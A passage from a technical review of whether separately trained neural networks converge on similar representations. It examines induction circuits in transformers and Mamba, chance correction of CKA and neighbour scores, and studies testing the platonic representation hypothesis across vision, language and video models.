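This is convincing evidence that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal organisation, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. People had chosen the bred network's ancestors, and symmetry appeared in them long before the skull did. Only one of the two networks learned by gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't show that two conventionally trained networks would differ this much. The evidence from language models is also indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not the same numbers of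 chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4's success doesn't show whether it uses one method for both.

Later studies suggest that gradient descent isn't the only cause of the fracturing. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the same drawing task, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can judge pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. A network's organisation may also affect later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks with identical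 outputs and finds that the well-organised ones are better at retaining what they have learned.

### Copying a pattern in a Transformer and a Mamba

Circuits in language models are harder to compare, but researchers understand a few of them well. One is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text mentions "Marie Curie", the circuit helps the model predict "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears.

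In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in Mamba, which has no attention and instead updates a running memory as it reads. In a transformer, one attention component records at "Curie" that the previous word was "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, another component uses this record to find "Curie" and copy it. To find Mamba's version, they replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a slightly different text, and measured how much the prediction changed. They found that Mamba also stores the two words together and retrieves the second when the first reappears, but it stores the pair one word late, at the word after "Curie", for reasons they don't know.

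They describe this as the same induction algorithm, which is reasonable if an algorithm means storing a pair and looking it up. The circuits' parts and timing differ, and they compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure.

They also included controls that studies of autoencoder features often lack. The best-matching features in a small transformer and a small Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two transformers with different random seeds and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did, although the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or symbol.

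### Language models on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they located the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

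Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. The clock and pizza algorithms show that even simple arithmetic allows more than one method.

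The study gives a good reason not to infer shared reasoning from a high similarity score. It doesn't show that the models reason differently, though, because nobody identified the steps any of them used. The high early score may not reflect learning either, since untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same test.

In another test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict one model's correctness. It was 66% accurate on other models, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Deleting the directions the classifier relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it, but because the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, those directions may contain little information about correctness.

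### What equal behaviour implies

Two networks that give the same output for every possible input are interchangeable when only the output matters. But they may use different features or steps to compute it, unless further assumptions hold, such as those used in some theorems, and their outputs may differ after damage or further training. The evidence is usually weaker than this, because researchers have only checked that the networks agree on a sample of inputs.

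We can infer more about how a network computes from its success on new inputs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test pairs in the rearrangement task are new combinations of familiar elements, so a network can succeed only by learning the rule. All the proposed explanations of these networks, whether based on circles, matrices or cosets, use the structure of the group. The need to generalise seems to limit networks to solutions that exploit some real regularity in the task, but it leaves more than one solution possible. The skull network did not have to generalise, because Kumar and colleagues trained it on every pixel it would have to draw.

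## The platonic representation hypothesis and the correction for chance

The networks in the previous section each learned a single small task. The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is about networks that learn many tasks from large amounts of varied data. They propose that such networks are converging on one statistical model of the world, by which they mean a representation of how likely the events behind the data are to occur, alone and together. They expect this convergence even when one network learns from images and another from text, because a photograph of a scene and a sentence describing it are partial records of the same events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of the things outside.

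The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Separately trained networks represent inputs in similar ways.
2. This similarity grows as networks become more capable.
3. The representation they are approaching is a model of the reality that produced their data.

Almost all of the measurements below concern how similar representations are and how that similarity grows. Huh and colleagues support the claim about reality mainly with a mathematical argument about an idealised world, and also with a small experiment on colour. They counted how often colours occur close together in photographs and used the counts to make a map that places frequently paired colours near each other. They made similar maps from two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three maps roughly resembled a standard colour space based on human perception.

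*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the step from convergence to a single underlying reality. A more modest version of the hypothesis would be only that models approach a shared description of whatever structure generates their observations. Huh and colleagues limit the hypothesis to networks that must do well at many tasks. Networks built for a single task, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may have little in common.

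### The original measurements

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. They also tested each model on 19 image classification tasks by training a simple classifier on its representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and calculated the average mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score within each group. Models in the better-performing groups had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied.

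However, 60 of the 78 models were ResNets trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give matching inputs similar vectors. They were trained on dozens of image collections, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images is likely to be weak and unusual, so part of the trend may reflect the networks' training data rather than their performance.

The second experiment compared vision models, which processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the images' captions. A picture of a bridge scores 0.3 if three of the ten images closest to it have captions that are also among the ten closest to its own caption.

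The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained to classify images, to represent them without labels (MAE and DINOv2), or to match them with captions (CLIP). Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's vectors over the whole caption, because the vector at the last token gave no strong signal. They cut off unusually large activations and scaled every vector to length one. They didn't know which layers should correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

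Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did, as expected from its training on captions, but this agreement fell after further training to classify images. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

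The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. Short captions may account for some of the gap, since they omit most of what a picture shows. On another set of images, longer captions led to higher scores. The score also falls on larger datasets.

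Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also counts pairs of unrelated inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose precise similarity may not be important. When they restricted CKA to nearby inputs, the trend became clearer as they included fewer neighbours, so the original evidence was already mainly about neighbours.

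### How unrelated networks get high scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that bigger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike. Bigger models have wider layers, which raise some scores by chance, and more layers from which to pick the best match.

The neighbour score expected by chance does not depend on the networks' width. If two unrelated networks each give one of n inputs k neighbours out of the other n − 1, each of the first network's neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the second, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

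For CKA, width matters a great deal. Suppose each network has d neurons, whose activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖, and we can estimate both parts:

- **Numerator.** YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products that average zero, so its expected square is about n. The total is about nd².
- **Denominator.** XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each about n, and roughly d² others with an expected square of about n. Its squared size is therefore about n²d + nd², which equals nd(n + d). The same is true of YᵀY, so the product of their sizes is also about nd(n + d).

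Dividing the two gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

When d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, the rate Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.2 with 256 neurons each, 0.5 with 1,024 and 0.8 with 4,096. In the comparison of vision and language models, layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the kernel, which compares each input with itself. In a very wide random layer, the vectors of different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the kernel has large numbers on its diagonal and relatively small ones everywhere else. Any two such kernels look alike. Debiased CKA, also called unbiased CKA, corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test on random matrices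 with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity.

Neurons in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all possible shufflings of the inputs. For two layers with the same effective dimension D, it is D/(n − 1), where

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

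and λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component. A layer might have 4,096 neurons but an effective dimension of only 50. Its chance CKA with a similar layer would then be about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, far below 0.8.

When researchers report only the highest score among all pairs of layers, models with more layers score higher by chance on any similarity measure. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have about 1,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

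### Correcting the score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by measuring how high the score gets when the images and captions no longer match:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the right captions, and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest.
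3. Repeat the second step 500 times. Sort the 500 results together with s and take the 476th of the 501 values as the threshold c, so that about 95% of the values are no higher.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0).

Shuffling breaks only the link between images and captions and leaves each network's geometry intact, including its width and effective dimension. The second step has to include the search for the best layer pair, because Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result.

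To see how the formula works, suppose the true CKA between two layers, meaning the value we would get from unlimited inputs, is 0.25 at every width d. In a simple random model that Gröger and colleagues analyse, the CKA measured on n inputs is roughly (0.25n + d)/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, shuffled scores barely vary, so the threshold is close to their average.

| Neurons per layer | Measured CKA | Threshold from shuffling | Calibrated CKA |
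|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The measured scores look like strong convergence, although the true similarity never changes. The correction barely changes the neighbour score because that score's chance level is low. With a threshold of 0.015, for example, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.145/0.985, or about 0.15.

The correction won't always recover the true value so closely. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a limited sample gives the right value on average for all pairs of networks. They add that finding a zero point by shuffling doesn't remove the bias that comes from testing only some of the possible inputs or neurons. Missing neurons are mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can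 record every neuron in an artificial network. Missing inputs are a problem for both, because no experiment can include every possible image.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 images and captions, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability rank.

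| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs lie near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the platonic one, since the same geometry implies the same neighbours, but not the reverse. They found the same pattern between video models and language models, although the neighbour score rose with language capability only for the two largest video models.

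The result that Huh and colleagues emphasised barely changes after the correction, because they had used the neighbour score. Their early trouble with CKA is also compatible with the raw correlation of 0.86, since a score can rise consistently but only slightly. The correction matters most for the idea that networks share a common endpoint. If all networks were approaching one kernel, we would expect calibrated CKA to rise as well.

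All 204 pairs still scored significantly above the shuffled level, by both CKA and the neighbour score. These results therefore support the claim that vision and language models are similar, but support for the claim that they become more similar depends on the measure.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that different networks' representations match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that ignores all but very short distances, and found no significant agreement for many of the pairs after calibration. This test may be too narrow. For vectors of length one, its similarity function gives two inputs at a distance of 0.5 a similarity of about four millionths, which leaves almost nothing to compare except each input with itself. With a function that took in longer distances, the agreement was significant but stopped growing among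 the larger models.

### Whether calibration can hide a trend

Shi and colleagues showed that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the highest shuffled score among all layer pairs, which tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension. These may not be the layers that agree best when the captions are correctly matched.

Suppose the best pair of layers in a small model scores 0.50 and has a chance level of 0.10, while another pair has a chance level of 0.20. The threshold is about 0.20, so the calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. In a larger model, the best pair scores 0.55 with the same chance level of 0.10, but the other pair's chance level is 0.40. The calibrated score drops to 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, even though the best pair agrees more.

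Shi and colleagues tested this by comparing each of four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA across layers.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
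| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, either the middle one or the last one, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

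That seems right, though their explanation may be incomplete. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum also reversed LLaMA-1's trend, which they had not predicted. The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is weak, because three sizes per family are too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The effect of calibration on unbiased CKA is also puzzling. Unbiased CKA's chance level is already about zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends with model size within one family at a time, whereas Gröger and colleagues used a capability ranking of all the models. It's unclear whether this explains such a large difference.

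The neighbour trend is not completely secure either. When Shi and colleagues skipped the seemingly minor step of cutting off unusually large activations, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models went from 0.84 to −0.92. The CKA trend also reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00. These results cover only one model family at one depth.

### Relations and distances

Unlike CKA, the neighbour score uses only nearby inputs and ignores how far apart they are. Either difference could explain why its trend survives calibration. Junwon You and colleagues tried to separate the two in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026.

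They needed a measure that covers all the inputs but, like the neighbour score, ignores exact distances, so they chose the minimum spanning tree. Building one means going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair whose members are not already connected through other links. This connects n inputs with n − 1 links. If the inputs form two distant clusters, all of an input's nearest neighbours may be in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

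You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. A shared link or neighbour counts fully only if the two networks place the inputs equally far apart, after adjusting for each network's overall scale. Otherwise it counts as

exp(−|ln(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances are 0.55 and 0.50, for example, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, as 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

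They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same shuffling procedure. The last two columns show the average rank correlation between a language model's capacity and its agreement with a given vision model, within each family of language models.

| What has to match | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept | Trend for neighbours | Trend for trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
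| Links and distances, τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Links and distances, τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Links and distances, τ = 0.01 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With distances left out, all 204 pairs agreed significantly more than shuffled pairs on both measures, and both trends were strong. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, and much less on distances. They found a similar pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

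The fall in agreement is weak evidence about distances, because a stricter test lowers any score. At τ = 0.01, a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's value to 0.37. The weaker trends are more informative, since multiplying every score by the same factor would leave a rank correlation unchanged. They suggest that larger models agree more on which inputs belong together, but that their agreement on the distances between inputs does not improve as much.

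Two networks could also put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently, which would preserve every neighbour and every link in the tree. Gröger and colleagues suggest something like this for the distances between neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested it by fitting curves from one network's squared distances to the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the difference in a typical pair. The vision and language models therefore differ in which distances are longer, not just in scale.

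Shi and colleagues also dispute that the spanning tree captures much global structure. A tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, such links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. This would explain why the neighbour and tree scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

For the five photographs in the second section, both networks' trees link the cat to the dog, the car to the truck, and the truck to the house. The fourth link joins the dog to the car in network A and to the house in network B. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75, although the networks arrange the groups quite differently and their CKA is only 0.10. All three shared links connect a photograph to its nearest neighbour.

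The links that join separate groups of neighbours carry the information about global structure. Shi and colleagues found that at least 93% of pairs of vision and language models shared more of these links than chance would predict. But they did not find reliable evidence that the number of shared links grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was 0.57 and was not statistically significant. Vision and language models thus seem to share some large-scale relations, but it's uncertain whether better models share more of them.

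## How detailed the agreement between image and text models is

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used about a thousand images with one caption each. A collection that small can show that a vision model and a language model sort things into similar groups, but it contains few items that are nearly alike. Two models agree coarsely if they recognise the same categories, such as cars, lighthouses and maps. They agree finely if they also rank items in the same order by their similarity to a given item, both within a category and across categories. For example, they would agree on which other cars are most like a given car, and on whether that car is more like a certain bus or a certain bicycle.

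In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that vision and language models agree only coarsely, and that this falls well short of the platonic representation hypothesis. Their measurements are thorough, but some suggest that the models agree on more than categories.

### Ten neighbours among thousands or millions

Suppose 11 of 1,024 photographs show cars. A good vision model gives each car the other ten as its nearest neighbours, and a good language model does the same with the captions. The neighbour score for the cars is then a perfect 1, however differently the two models arrange the cars among themselves. A collection of 15 million photographs with the same share of cars would contain about 160,000 of them, and the ten nearest would depend on finer distinctions. In Koepke and colleagues' example, the vision model picks cars in the same pose, while the language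 model picks captions that mention the same make and model, so the neighbours don't match even though both choices are sensible.

Koepke and colleagues started from the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. They then used each model to find neighbours in much larger collections, with up to 1 million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned images from the web. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, the 10-nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score hardly changed when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

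Pairs of models from the same modality did much better. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time in collections of up to 1 million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Each of these pairs shares a training recipe, which should make the models easy to match. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, agreed less often, but their agreement still held up far better than that of any vision-language pair as the collections grew. None of the three same-modality scores fell by more than about half.

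The drop doesn't seem to come from the choice of models or layers. Koepke and colleagues found it with larger models, with other vision and language models, and when they chose the best layers again for each collection size. They had Google's Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia images. These captions raised the scores but didn't prevent the drop.

Better language models no longer agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 when agreement was measured on each item's ten nearest neighbours among a million items. This may partly be because every model scored close to zero, which left little room for a trend. The trend returned when 1% of the items counted as neighbours. Koepke and colleagues infer that the original trend reflected agreement on broad categories. The same inference applies to the "local" agreement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*,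 where a neighbourhood of ten items was also about 1% of the collection.

### Whether a fixed number of neighbours is a fair test

Adding pictures to a collection doesn't change how the models represent the original 1,024 items, so the score falls only because the models are being compared on a harder task. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, two identical representations would agree on the nearest neighbours in a collection of any size. Comparing a fixed number of neighbours, k, is therefore a fair test of whether two models have the same representation, but a poor measure of how much they share.

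Chance agreement also falls as the collection grows, from about 1% among 1,024 items to about 0.00007% among 15 million. The measured score is about 14 times chance in the small collection and about 12,000 times chance in the large one. Koepke and colleagues give about 800 times for the large collection, but that figure matches the chance level for 1 million items. They set this ratio aside because, they argue, a high multiple of chance with only 1% overlap indicates partial, coarse agreement.

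The ratio could also reflect finer agreement than that. If both models narrowed the 15 million items down to the same 1,250 and then each picked ten of those at random, they would share about 0.8% of their neighbours, which is the observed score. A group of 1,250 is much narrower than "cars". However, a score of 0.008 amounts to only about 80 shared neighbours across all 1,024 queries. When Koepke and colleagues looked at examples from the large collections, most of the matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. The ratio therefore shows that the agreement isn't accidental, but not how fine it is.

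In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues took one query image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had an image model, DINOv2, find its nearest neighbour among 49 other images per class. A language model, OpenLLaMA, did the same using very long captions of the images. The nearest neighbour belonged to the query's class 46.1% of the time for DINOv2 and 58.0% of the time for OpenLLaMA, but the two models chose the same item only about 11% of the time.

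They took the 11% as a sign that the models organise the images within a class differently. But if both models always picked the same class, right or wrong, and then chose at random among its 49 images, they would pick the same image only 2% of the time. The models therefore agree on more than the class, though far from everything.

### Several captions for one picture

A picture can fit many captions, and vice versa. In the full Wikipedia collection, 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image, and 24.6% of images have more than one caption.

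Koepke and colleagues tested how the agreement between image and text models changes when each item has several matches. Their dataset has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph. The 10-nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 when they went from one image per prompt to 12, and from 0.110 to 0.008 when they added captions for each photograph.

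These drops provide little information about the models. With 12 images per prompt, all ten of an image's nearest neighbours can be other images for the same prompt. Those images share a single caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model must come from other prompts. CKA and RSA, which compare all pairs of items, stayed almost constant as the number of images grew, with CKA remaining between 0.63 and 0.66. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the result as a limitation of the neighbour score.

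The same problem may explain part of the drop in the large collections. The Wikipedia images include 2,716 with the caption "coat of arms". The team removed exact duplicates but kept captions that differ by a word or two, and a language model has little basis for choosing among those. The long Gemini captions should have reduced this problem, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Agreement relative to the same-modality ceiling

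Koepke and colleagues compared 12 language models with DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, using Gemini captions of various lengths. They corrected the agreement scores for chance by shuffling the image-caption pairs, and used the agreement between good models of the same modality as a ceiling.

| What they compared | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of agreement between vision models |
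|---|---|
| All images, by CKA | 83–92% |
| Class averages, by RSA | about 84% of the least similar vision pair |
| Images within one class, by RSA | 77–85% |
| All images, by RSA | 51–58% |

CKA is high because it gives more weight to the strongest directions of variation, where the models agree best. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when only their three largest principal components were kept, and adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55. The remaining components are not just noise, since adding them barely lowered agreement between pairs of vision models or pairs of language models.

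Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently, and that they differ most in the finest structure. The within-class result doesn't fit this conclusion well. If the models differed mainly in the details within a category, the within-class figure should be the lowest in the table, but it is far above the figure for all images.

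The figure for all images depends almost entirely on comparisons between classes, because with 1,000 equally large classes, more than 99.9% of pairs join images from different classes. RSA therefore mostly measures whether two models agree about unrelated things, such as whether a particular teapot is more like a particular lizard than a particular bus. Vision models largely agree with one another about such comparisons, which suggests they aren't arbitrary, although Huh and colleagues had questioned whether they matter. The RSA between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, for example, is about 0.82.

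One possible explanation is that the two kinds of model represent similar properties but weight them differently. Suppose the vision model gives more weight to the background and the language model to the object. Among pictures of dogs, both models would sort by background, so they would agree. They would also agree on class averages, where the backgrounds largely cancel out. But the vision model would put a dog on a beach closer to a boat on a beach than to a dog in the snow, while the language model would put it closer to the dog in the snow. This would produce the pattern in the table. It would also mean that the two representations differ partly by a stretch, like the one in the first section's example, which a linear map could undo. We can't test this with Koepke and colleagues' scores, which compare the representations without fitting a map.

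The percentages also depend on the ceiling. A within-class figure of 77–85% of the vision ceiling could reflect a lower ceiling, better agreement between vision and language, or both. Language models agree with each other very closely on order within a class, at 0.94 to 0.98, so using their agreement as the ceiling might give a lower percentage.

Some of the disagreement may also come from a shortage of data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones, and they take this as evidence that scarce data makes representations noisy. They attribute what the representations share to the relations between objects and their attributes. Features of this kind, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders, often matched across modalities better than the full representations.

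### How much captions leave out

Image and text models can't agree closely about details the caption doesn't mention. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement rose with caption length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the Gemini captions got longer, while pairs of language models scored 0.92 to 0.99 at every length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information rather than from missing information.

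That seems plausible but isn't fully established. Two language models process the same caption, whereas a vision model and a language model process different records of the same scene. Agreement between two language models given captions written by different people would be a fairer ceiling. Even a thousand-word caption may omit details that a vision model relies on.

Models trained on images and text together offer a useful comparison. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the 10-nearest-neighbour score on 1,024 images at a time from DOCCI, a dataset with long human-written descriptions. CLIP's image and text encoders scored 0.29 with each other, and those of SigLIP 2, a similar model, scored 0.26. The best pairs of separately trained vision and text models scored higher, above 0.3, although CLIP and SigLIP 2 had to read the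 long captions in pieces. A newer joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored 0.45, and pairs of models of the same modality scored about 0.5.

CLIP learned to place each picture near its own caption, but that apparently doesn't make its image and text encoders agree on the other neighbours. The low scores of separately trained models therefore look like weaker evidence against convergence. Agreement also depends on what the text model is trained to do. The best text models in Herbst and colleagues' comparison were embedding models rather than ordinary language models, and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a small text encoder trained on paired descriptions matched DINOv2 better than language models of up to 72 billion parameters did.

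Herbst and colleagues also found that reducing a language model's representation from 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions down to about 100 principal components preserved most of its neighbour agreement with a vision model. Much stronger compression destroyed the agreement. So even at this coarse level, the models share more than a few broad distinctions.

Huh and colleagues expected agreement to be incomplete when images and text carry different information, but left open how much this matters. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's authors, for discussing their disagreements openly, but don't say which of their points he accepts.

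### Whether newer language models are still getting closer

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. Using 19 language models from the original study, they fitted a line that predicts a model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, then tested it on 36 newer models. An R² of 1 means the line predicts the newer models' agreement perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing their average, and a negative value means it does worse.

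| Benchmark | Original models, neighbour score | Newer models, neighbour score | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
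| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The trend in the neighbour score partly continued on the first two benchmarks, which are close to what language models learn in training. On the other four, it seemed to level off for newer models. Many newer models had extra training to follow instructions or reason, but that doesn't explain the change. Among 25 recent models without such training, the trend failed on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag (−0.23) and Wikitext (−0.27).

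A negative R² rules out the old line but not a slower rise. For example, if the line predicts scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three models that score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, R² is −54 even though agreement still increases with capability. Koepke and colleagues therefore also fitted flexible curves to the RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models, and the curves flattened among the newer models. However, they varied only the language models, which they compared with four sizes of DINOv2. If the vision model limits agreement, improving the language model can't help much.

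Herbst and colleagues found that the correlation between a language model's MMLU accuracy and its neighbour score depends heavily on the captions. They compared 21 language models, old and new, with DINOv3 on several datasets. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, so the higher correlation comes from describing clearly what is in the picture, not from the length of the caption. On a third dataset, with short synthetic captions, the correlation was only 0.26 and not significant.

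ARC scores also tracked agreement on DOCCI, with a correlation of 0.73, but GSM8K scores did not. Herbst and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the world is useful for both describing and recognising things, while skill at mathematics has less to do with what pictures show.

The two studies are compatible, because a correlation across old and new models can be strong even if the newest ones have stopped improving, and because Koepke and colleagues ran their trend test on the original, rather uninformative Wikipedia captions. Repeating it with all 55 models on DOCCI would show whether the levelling off is real. Both studies used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so neither shows that better models agree more on fine details.

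### Video, sound and 3D shapes

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined why the original scores were so low. It compared 85 vision models and variants with a range of language models, using 1,024 ten-second video clips, each with ten captions by different people. A video shows more of a scene than a photograph does, and several people's captions describe more of it than one person's.

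With one frame and one caption, the best score was about 0.21. Averaging an image model's vectors over several frames raised it only to about 0.22. The highest scores came from VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text. Using more frames and captions brought some scores close to 0.4, without any change to the models.

These results suggest that Huh and colleagues' scores were low largely because the models had too little information about each scene. But a score of 0.4, based on each clip's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 clips, is mostly evidence of coarse agreement. Zhu and colleagues also found that current models struggle when the wrong answers closely resemble the right one.

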